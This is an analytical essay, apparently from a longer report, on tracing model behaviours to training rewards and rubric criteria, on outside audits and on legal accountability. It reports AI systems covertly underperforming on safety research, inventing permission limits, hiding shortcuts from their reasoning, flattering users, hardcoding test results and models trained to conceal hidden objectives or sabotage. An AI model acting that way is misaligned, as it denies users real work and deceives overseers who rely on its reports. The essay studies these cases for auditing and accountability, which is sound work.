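Retiring the personality was an intervention, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 afterwards. If the personality's former users then saw them as rarely as everyone else, the total would have fallen by about 66%. The drop confirms that the personality setting produced many of the mentions. It doesn't show which reward taught the model to write them, because retiring the personality changed only the instructions given to a finished model.

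The comparison of rewards is better evidence. A reward unaffected by creatures would score them higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only 1.3% of the time.

This figure somewhat overstates the case, because OpenAI picked out the reward after looking at the results. If 50 rewards neither favored nor penalized goblins, there would be an even chance that at least one would produce a result this strong by luck. However, OpenAI had already linked the goblins to the Nerdy personality, and the reward that stood out was the one for that personality, so luck is unlikely to explain both the strong result and the match.

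OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but a small difference could have been enough. Under the idealized update used earlier to split a trait's growth among criteria, the share p of outputs that contain a word changes by

Δp ≈ η × p(1 − p) × u

where η is the learning rate and u is the average advantage of outputs with the word minus that of outputs without it. For a rare word, 1 − p is close to 1, so each update makes the word more common by a proportion of about ηu, however rare it was to begin with. Growth of 1% per update would add up to 175% in about 100 updates. Real training is less regular, since most groups of answers contain no goblins at all, but compounding helps explain how a weak preference can turn a rare word into a habit.

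It is less clear whether the creatures themselves earned the higher scores. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but the same scores could have come from a reward for playful writing in general, which happened to include goblins. As with the sympathetic openings, an investigator could replace "a little goblin" with "a little problem" in saved outputs and score them again. Unchanged scores would suggest that the creatures weren't the source of the reward, and that any new reward for playfulness might bring back a similar tic. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

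The parallel growth with and without the Nerdy prompt is also a correlation, though it fits OpenAI's explanation well. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, the word's probability grows by about the same factor wherever it is small. For example, it might double both where it was 1 in 1,000 and where it was 1 in 100,000. We would therefore expect equal proportional growth if the personality training had changed parameters that the model uses in all conversations. But a second reward that favored whimsical language everywhere could produce the same pattern. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

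GPT-5.5 supplies a partial test. Because it mentioned goblins without ever having the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, the old system prompt can't have been the only cause. The habit must have come from training, although the reward and the reused outputs could both have contributed. To separate them, OpenAI would need four versions of the model:

| | Creature examples kept | Creature examples filtered out |
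|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | Both possible causes | Reward only |
| Nerdy reward removed | Reused examples only | Neither |

If the feedback loop works as OpenAI describes, the version trained with only the reused examples should still pick up some of the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model doesn't mention goblins, that would show that the combination worked, but not whether either change alone would have been enough. Because the effect is so large, one or two short training runs per version might be enough to detect it.

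Even that experiment would trace the behavior only as far as the reward. OpenAI hasn't published the reward's wording or said who wrote it or whether it had separate criteria. In the parts of the Nerdy system prompt that it did publish, OpenAI asks for "playful use of language" and never mentions creatures. If the reward's instructions were similar, the preference for goblins may have come from the way a judge interpreted "playful". In that case, nobody wrote a bad criterion, and the investigator would need the judge's verdicts to go further.

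### Why goblins were easy to trace

A simple text search can count uses of "goblin" in every output OpenAI has saved, including outputs from before anyone knew there was a problem. Someone still has to check whether a word is out of place, as the frogs show, but "goblin" has few ordinary uses in answers about software. Needless emergency referrals are much harder to count, because a judge has to read the user's symptoms as well as the answer, and its mistakes can create a false trend or hide a real one.

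Mentions of goblins were concentrated in one personality, so OpenAI could narrow its search to the reward designed for that personality. An overcautious habit in medical answers might instead be spread evenly across users and have dozens of plausible sources. OpenAI had also kept the outputs from training, so it could compare their scores under individual rewards, and it could search the fine-tuning data. Without the outputs, it would have known which personality mentioned goblins most but not which reward favored them.

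Even with these advantages, about four months passed between the first count and the decision to retire the personality, probably in large part because the habit seemed harmless in November. During that time, another model started training on the same data.

### Several suspects in one update

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious behavior. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

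OpenAI first explained the behavior on April 29, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI now thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

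One change was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.4 higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, flattery loses 0.14 points overall (0.9 × −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the primary reward's share falls to 60%, flattery gains 0.04. Training would then encourage flattery, even though the primary reward still scores it 0.2 lower.

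In this example, the cause could be the new reward, its weight or the weakness of the original penalty. Changing any one of them enough would stop training from encouraging flattery. Overlapping criteria present the same difficulty, which explains why OpenAI could name likely contributors without saying how much each one contributed.

The rollback is strong evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, because users got more balanced answers when the old model returned, but it can't show which part of the update mattered. OpenAI writes that it often tests changes independently before combining them, so it may already have had models with only one of the changes. But its tests before release didn't include one for sycophancy. Running such a test on those single-change models would have measured the effect of each change alone with little extra work, though it would have missed effects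 that appear only in combination. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI named would take eight models.

The review reports no such comparison, and OpenAI calls its conclusions an "early assessment". OpenAI says it had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs-up reward seems the most likely cause, but the published evidence doesn't show that the update would have been safe without it.

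### An accidental penalty and an unexplained decline

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case whose cause was already known. In a small training run, unconnected to any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's measurements, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

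Google also had a comparable run in which the grading process could no longer see the model's reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is the closest any of the four investigations came to an ablation, and it connects the model's silence about shortcuts to one penalty and the text that penalty covered. Comparable runs may still differ in other ways, however, and Google had the advantage of starting with a known mistake and measuring its effect.

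OpenAI reported on November 4, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research without telling the user. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the items in a hidden rubric when the work looked like safety research, compared with 16% when it looked like capabilities research, according to the main result quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

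According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 percentage points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the graders used in that training scored covertly reduced help higher than either an open refusal or full completion. The Russian business outlet Инк also reports that OpenAI found a grader that scored covert refusals higher than open ones. OpenAI could not establish that this grader had caused the behavior.

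The other possible cause was a supervised fine-tuning dataset. Training on it made the model more likely to invent permission limits or stop work on safety grounds, but further experiments didn't show that it could explain Astra's behavior by itself. When OpenAI subtracted the parameter change associated with this dataset from the finished model, the gap disappeared. Unlike an ablation that repeats the training without the data, this method edits the model after training. It could have removed a general tendency towards caution that the model had also learned from other data, and OpenAI did not treat the result as settling the cause.

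### How far each trace got

| Behavior | Level reached | Main evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature words in OpenAI's models | One reward, with reused fine-tuning data as a likely second source | Higher scores for outputs with creatures; parallel growth with and without the personality | About four months from first count to first fix; between five and six to the published explanation |
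| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | One update, with a new reward among several suspected changes | Rollback of the whole update; OpenAI's assessment of its parts | One week from full rollout to the detailed review |
| Unmentioned shortcuts in a small Google model | One penalty and the text it applied to | Comparison with a similar run | Not reported |
| Weaker safety research by GPT-6 Astra | Reinforcement-learning stage; one grader and one dataset under suspicion | Matched tasks; measurements during training; subtraction of parameter changes | Eleven weeks from first notice to publication, with the cause still open |

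The GPT-4o review was quick partly because it stopped at a list of plausible contributors. OpenAI could restore the old model without knowing which change had caused the problem. Similarly, removing the whole Nerdy reward made it unnecessary to find out which words in its instructions had led to goblins. A developer that wants to keep most of a reward has more reason to find out which part caused the problem. For example, a reward for medical caution might cause some needless referrals, but deleting it could make the model miss real emergencies.

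Judging by Astra, the size of a behavior is a poor guide to how easy it is to trace. The 6-point gap was large enough to study, and OpenAI measured it with a matched test. But a grader and a dataset could each have encouraged the same caution, so to trace it OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the grader, without the dataset, and without both, as with criteria A and C. For a model of Astra's size, that would cost far more than the $1,500 runs in the earlier examples.

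These cases probably make tracing look easier than it usually is. The goblins, the flattery and the stalled safety projects all came to light because users or employees noticed something odd. A model that advised slightly too many people to go to the emergency room might never seem odd to any one of them, so nobody would look for the reward responsible.

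## What could an outside auditor establish?

An outside auditor needs the developer's rubrics and verdicts to test a claim about one criterion, and must retrain the model to confirm it. Real audits are much more limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, as Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

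### From questioning a model to retraining it

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model prompts and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the model's development, including code, documentation and training data.

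Black-box access is enough to measure a behavior. An auditor can give the chest-pain model hundreds of pulled-muscle cases, count the needless emergency referrals, and vary the prompts to see what triggers them. More queries may help here more than deeper access. When Goyal and colleagues tested ways to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals, though they used small classifiers, not language models. But the chest-pain model's answers could look the same whether the behavior came from criterion A, a judge's misreading or a physician's example answers.

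Some developers also publish a specification of how the model should behave. If the specification limits emergency referrals to cases where the symptoms warrant them, the auditor can show that the model departs from the developer's stated aim. If it includes an instruction to err on the side of caution, the habit may be what the developer intended. Either way, the comparison doesn't show which criteria the developer derived from the specification or how the judge applied them.

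Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, show when the habit appeared. If the rate of needless referrals was 2% before rubric training and 11% afterwards, the auditor can concentrate on that stage. If the rate was already 11% before rubric training, no rubric criterion introduced the habit, although one may have stopped later training from removing it. With the weights, the auditor can also look for internal features that are active when the model recommends the emergency room, but finding them doesn't by itself show which criteria strengthened them.

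To test a claim about one criterion, an auditor needs to be able to read the rubrics, verdicts and training data. If the verdicts on A never differed within any group of answers, the auditor can rule out any direct influence from A. If they did differ, the auditor can check how they covary with needless referrals and how the judge rules on edited answers. This evidence can make the claim more or less credible, but can't settle it.

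To establish that a rubric criterion caused a behavior, an auditor needs the power to order retraining. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. An auditor who can have the system rebuilt can compare versions trained with and without a suspected criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small scale, using whole rubrics. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on rubrics from two different generators, then scored both versions against experts' rubrics for 500 other prompts. The version trained on rubrics from their own method scored higher at every checkpoint they evaluated.

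Outsiders can already run such experiments on open models. *WildTrace* (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 3. Reproducing a developer's training run exactly is harder. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two versions of a small OLMo 2 model, both fine-tuned with the Allen Institute's public code. Both versions used that code's default of averaging the loss, whereas the institute's own logged run summed it. The comparison between the two versions is therefore fair, but neither exactly reproduces the institute's run. An auditor who retrains a model likewise measures a criterion's effect under the auditor's own recipe, which may differ from its effect in the released model.

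Proposals for stronger audits don't yet include orders to retrain a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is possible today and relies mainly on black-box access for weeks or a few months. At the second level, auditors see subsets of the training data. At the third, which the paper dates to early 2027 at best, they see the training data as a whole and have the authority to examine any system or decision, which would presumably include rubrics and verdicts. None of the methods listed for the four levels involves retraining a model to find out what caused a behavior.

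### Four teams and a model with a secret

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much auditors can find out about a model trained to conceal an objective. Four teams examined the model without knowing that objective or how Anthropic had trained it.

The model's objective was to produce whatever reward models score highly, even when they score it highly by mistake. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as a preference for movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the quirks and conceal its objective. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned the general objective and not only the individual quirks.

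Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to reveal it. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, failed. Because no other team had such limited access, the failure could reflect the team's skill as much as its access. The game was also easier than a real investigation, because the training data contained documents that described the quirks in plain language. An auditor searching the data of an ordinary rubric-trained model would rarely find the explanation written out.

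Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success again depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. These rates may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop them.

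### What later benchmarks changed

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models instead of one. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained not to admit it. The study used two methods for each kind of training. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behavior.

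| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a chosen opening, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

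The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, which weakens the impression from Anthropic's game that success depends on such access. This result is little evidence about whether auditors need the training data, however, because none of the tools searched it.

How a model had learned its behavior affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behavior from documents describing it. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly to conceal the behavior. Ordinary rubric training doesn't give a model documents describing its habits, so the lower figure may be closer to an auditor's success rate on rubric-trained models. But most habits that come from rubrics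 aren't concealed, which should make them easier to find.

Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Other tests had more encouraging results for auditors, but the tasks were easier. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that the feature for a planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, ranked first in all six runs. The ranking was based on comparing text that showed the objective with text that didn't, so an auditor would need to have noticed the behavior already. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026),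 a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

### Why finding an objective doesn't identify its source

Two models can acquire the same objective through different training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model from Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced the original's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization. The new model also exploited the quirks, including those left out of its preference training. An auditor who correctly described either model's objective could still be wrong about the kind of training that produced it. In *AuditBench*, each behavior appears in models trained in four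 different ways, and the agent gets full credit without identifying how the model it examines was trained.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature inside the rebuilt model that was active when the model added a movie recommendation, an unnecessary decimal place or an appeal to vote. This suggests that a single mechanism connects habits that look unrelated. Someone repairing a model could find this more useful than the name of a criterion. But an auditor can't learn from the feature who wrote the training material or how a judge scored it.

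The five quirks left out of the second stage are even harder to trace. No reward favored them, so even an auditor with every verdict from that stage could not find one that explained them. They came from the earlier documents, combined with what the model had generalized from the other quirks. An auditor who looked only for a criterion that mentioned the behavior would find none and might wrongly conclude that the rewards had played no part.

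### What a lineage record would contain

To trace a behavior to a criterion, the auditor needs records made during training. A lineage record could consist of two linked tables, one with a row for each version of each criterion and the other with a row for each verdict.

| Field | What the developer records | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion version | The exact text, with an identifier that changes whenever the text does | To know which wording was in use at each step |
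| Author or generating model | A coded identity for a person, or a model's name, version and instructions | To separate an expert's choice from a model's |
| Parent criterion | The version or versions from which this one came, and whether someone split, merged or reworded them | To follow a line back to the expert's original |
| Weight | The weight and the formula that combined the criteria | To recalculate the reward |
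| Judge version and prompt | The judging model, its full instructions and the text it received | To run the judge again |
| Verdict | Met or unmet, with identifiers for the prompt and the answer | To split each advantage by criterion |
| Checkpoint | The training step and the version of the model that wrote the answer | To see when a criterion could have had an effect |

The developer should record the formula with the weight because, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria differently changed the model's behavior even though their wording stayed the same. The developer also has to keep the model's answers so the auditor can look for traits that no criterion mentions.

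Parts of such a record already exist. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, stores each version of a reward with its parent version and a list of the criteria that changed. It also stores each measurement with the versions of the reward and the check that produced it. The dataset in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) goes further in one respect by preserving the reasoning behind each rubric and the steps the judge took to reach each verdict.

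The record would be small. A run with 100,000 prompts, 8 answers per prompt, 10 passes through the data and 20 criteria per rubric produces

100,000 × 8 × 10 × 20 = 160 million verdicts

Each row needs only a few identifiers and the verdict, since the texts are in the other table. At 100 bytes per row, the verdicts take up 16 gigabytes, about as much as one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. The 8 million answers would add 32 gigabytes at 4,000 characters each. If the judge also wrote a 600-character explanation for every verdict, that would add 96 gigabytes, and the whole record would still fit on a laptop.

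Saving a checkpoint of the model at every step would take far more space. An auditor needs these checkpoints to estimate each criterion's effect from gradients, but can calculate covariances without them. A developer could keep every verdict but only occasional checkpoints.

### If storage is cheap, what is the obstacle?

The main obstacle is that outsiders usually can't make a developer keep the record, show it to them or retrain a model. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist giving auditors access because of trade secrets and privacy. Rubrics raise both concerns, because a competitor could train its own model on them and a log of who wrote what could expose experts who were promised anonymity. A detailed record could also become evidence against the developer, which gives the developer a reason not to keep one.

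Secure access could deal with much of this. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, see codes instead of names, and publish only conclusions. Casper and colleagues discuss similar technical, physical and legal safeguards.

It's harder to make sure that the record is genuine. An auditor could run the judge again on a random sample of answers. If 1% of the verdicts were false, a sample of 300 would contain at least one 95% of the time. But the judge in Hisada and colleagues' study changed about 7% of its verdicts through inconsistency alone, so the auditor couldn't tell the false entries from innocent disagreements.

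A better safeguard is for the developer to send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log every day during training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code, so the developer couldn't alter the log later without detection. But the developer could still enter false data before calculating the hash. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes tamper-evident logging of this general kind in its highest level, projected for late 2027 at the earliest.

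Even with an honest record, an auditor would need the developer's computers to retrain a large model. Outsiders could use the same rubrics to train a smaller one, but a criterion that changes a small model's behavior may not have the same effect on a large one.

### What the law requires

No law discussed here clearly requires developers to keep individual criteria and verdicts. The EU AI Act comes closest: according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must maintain technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to keeping this documentation up to date (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance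 Reprieve* that the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

Annex XI of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the documentation to cover, among other things, training methods, key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A model trained on rubrics is designed to optimize its rubric scores, so this wording arguably covers the use of rubrics. But a provider could probably comply by describing the method and naming the qualities it rewards, such as accuracy and caution, without disclosing any criteria. The Act also gives the Commission, but not an independent auditor, the right to request further information when assessing compliance. The Commission might obtain rubrics that way in a particular case, if the provider had kept them.

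The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would apply to a chest-pain model sold for triaging emergency patients, are more specific. The technical documentation for such a system must describe labeling procedures where relevant, which would probably include the instructions for physicians who choose the better of two answers. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a judge that applies a rubric during reinforcement learning, because the judge scores new answers rather than labeling a fixed dataset. These rules don't apply yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

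American state law requires less. California's training-data law, AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the types of labels in them. One sentence about rubric scores might be enough to comply. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that its definition of these is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, so a needless trip to the emergency room certainly wouldn't either.

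### A test with planted criteria

Before legislators require lineage records, it would help to know whether auditors can use them. Researchers could test this by planting criteria in a set of rubrics, training models on those rubrics, and asking auditors to identify the planted criteria without being told what they are.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in an answer, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus. AI agents then searched the training logs for when this began. The agents saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus.

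The best agent came within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late, but the habit had developed so gradually that the estimate still fell within the researchers' range of plausible starting points. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three of the runs entirely. So an investigator with training logs can often see when a habit took hold, even without separate verdicts. But the agents didn't have to pick the cause from several candidates, because each run had only one bonus and it was outside the rubric.

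A decisive test would plant the cause in the rubrics, among criteria that don't produce the behavior. Suppose 20 general lines recur across thousands of rubrics, and the planted one, "shows concern for the user's safety", leads to needless referrals. Another line, "says when to seek emergency care", looks like a likelier cause, but nearly every answer meets it, so it has almost no influence on training. An auditor who read only the rubrics would probably blame the second line, while one who also had the verdicts could see that it rarely separated one answer from another.

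The researchers would need to retrain each model without its planted line to confirm that the line caused the behavior. Two of the eight bonuses in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no visible effect, and it would be unfair to blame an auditor for missing one like that. In a few models, the behavior should come from fine-tuning examples instead, so that the right answer is "none of these criteria".

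After naming a line, auditors should also predict how far the rate would fall if the developer removed it. An auditor could guess the right line from a plausible story, but the size of its effect is much harder to guess. Several teams should work at each level of access, so that one weak team doesn't decide the result, as one may have in Anthropic's game.

An auditor who guesses among 20 lines is right 5% of the time and has a 1.2% chance of identifying the planted line in at least three of ten models. If each planted line changes the behavior by 5 points and identical runs vary by 2.2, the earlier formula gives about three runs per condition. Ten models with different planted lines and one shared baseline would take 33 runs, which would cost about $50,000 at Hong and colleagues' price. If auditors with complete verdicts did no better than those who could only question the model, there would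 be little reason to make developers hand over the verdicts.

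## Who can be held to account when no single cause can be shown?

A court or regulator can require a developer to explain a harmful behavior, pay for the damage and fix the model, even if it doesn't know which criterion caused the behavior. Identifying the criterion is essential only for blaming its author.

People call all of these things "accountability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and so overlook other parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what one did. The table separates four senses of the word "accountability" as they apply to the model that sends 11% of people with a pulled muscle to the emergency room.

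| Sense | In the chest-pain case | Does it need a trace to one criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the outcome | Would fewer people have gone to the emergency room without criterion A? | Yes, if the charge is against A or its author |
| Having to explain it | Who approved the training, and what did they check? | No |
| Having to pay for it | Who compensates a patient who comes to harm? | Usually not |
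| Having to fix it | Who must bring the rate down? | Only if the developer wants to keep the rest of the rubric |

A developer can explain who chose the judge and which tests the model passed even if nobody knows why the model behaves as it does. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and explained itself without establishing which change had caused the flattery.

### Why it can seem that nobody is responsible

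In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, returns to it. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. When many people contribute to a system, it is unclear who caused the harm. Developers also treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", which hides the fault, or blame the computer itself. Software companies use their terms of service to disclaim liability for products they own.

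Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes the stronger claim that when a machine learns in use, nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. He argues that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and could have acted differently. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find any error in it, but the maker of a neural network can only test how it behaves, and a machine that learns by trial and error in use is bound to make mistakes. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that the elevator would do this.

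Suppose a physician writes the criterion "advises prompt care if the symptoms suggest a heart problem". A model splits it into simpler criteria, one of which is "advises urgent care". The judge credits this criterion only when an answer mentions the emergency room, and nobody tests the judge on the new wording. A reviewer at the developer approves all the criteria after reading only a sample. Managers then release the model after tests that cover heart attacks but not pulled muscles.

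The physician did not write the harmful line, the reviewer saw nothing wrong with it, and the managers may not have seen it. The expanding model and the judge can't bear moral blame. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts that an organization can do more harm than its members' individual wrongs account for, even after we give each member their share of the blame.

Matthias's argument is less convincing here than for the elevator, which kept learning after it was sold. Rubric training happens before release, so the developer can test the finished model. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they can't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But a developer that measures a rate of 11% and still chooses to release the model can foresee the result, even if it can't predict which users will go to the hospital needlessly, just as a drug company can foresee side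 effects without knowing which patients will have them.

Thompson also rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which would excuse everyone in turn. The people who wrote the overlapping criteria A and C could each say much the same, since removing either criterion alone hardly changes the rate. Under Thompson's test, an action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the outcome. Without C, A would still have produced most of the needless referrals, so A counts as a cause of them.

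Ignorance is no excuse when it is negligent, so executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Fan and Yoon showed that small judge models often give credit for content an answer doesn't contain. A developer that uses such a judge without checking it would struggle to plead ignorance.

### The developer chose the process

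We can hold the developer to account for designing the process that led to an outcome, even if we can't say who caused the outcome or which criterion mattered. The developer decided to let a model rewrite the criteria, chose the judge and set the tests for release.

Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between two parties. One has to explain and justify its conduct to the other, which can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose penalties. The party held to account may be the one with the most money, the best ability to explain or the most senior position, even if it did not directly cause the harm. A developer usually has all three advantages over a physician who wrote a few hundred criteria.

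Processes have many designers too, and some will have left by the time anything goes wrong. Thompson therefore proposes naming overseers in advance to watch for weaknesses in an organization and get them corrected. If they neglect this, they can be blamed even when many people contributed to the failure. For rubric training, a developer could put one person in charge of how models change criteria and another in charge of the judge, each with the authority to stop a training run.

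Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict. The engineers who know a judge's weaknesses best are often the ones who chose it. An outside overseer would need access to the judge's verdicts to learn as much.

### Paying without finding the cause

Product liability law has long let injured people recover damages without showing that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, they have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. For example, someone hurt when a car's brakes fail doesn't have to identify the worker who fitted them.

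This suits the chest-pain model well, because the product is the finished model and the supposed defect is its behavior. Deciding what counts as a defect is harder. Brakes should always work, but a model that never sent anyone to the hospital needlessly would probably miss some heart attacks. A court would need evidence about how often the model makes each kind of mistake, and could get it by testing the model without looking at the rubrics.

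Courts have sometimes gone further and made companies pay when nobody could tell which of them had caused the injury. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell attributed her tumor to DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years neither side could establish whose pills her mother had taken.

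The court began with its own decision in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards another man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court had held both hunters liable unless they could clear themselves. Applying that rule to a handful of the 200 drug companies would have been unfair, since the real manufacturer might not be among them. The court instead voted four to three to let claimants sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question.

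Suppose 1,000 women each win $1 million, and one company sold 20% of the drug. It pays each woman $200,000, or $200 million in total. It would have paid the same total if the roughly 200 women who took its pills had identified it and collected in full. But in any single case, there is an 80% chance that the company did not cause the injury. Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent, arguing that the ruling abandoned the requirement of a causal connection.

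A patient suing the developer of the chest-pain model doesn't need *Sindell*, because they know which model they used. The ruling is more relevant to dividing damages among the people and companies that supplied criteria, but the analogy is still poor. Every company's DES was equally dangerous, so a company's share of sales was a fair measure of the harm it did. A vendor that supplied 10% of the criteria may have written every line about urgent care, or none of them. The *Sindell* claimants also accused the drug companies of negligence, while a physician who wrote a reasonable criterion has done nothing wrong and shouldn't have to prove their innocence.

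The idea of paying in proportion carries over better. If one vendor wrote both A and C, by the logic of *Sindell* it could bear 9/11 of each loss, the share of needless referrals that the pair adds. But calculating that share would require retraining, and the result would depend on the chosen baseline.

The court also observed that the companies had helped make proof unavailable by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear. A developer that throws away its judge's verdicts contributes to the lack of proof more directly.

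### What the EU's new liability rules cover

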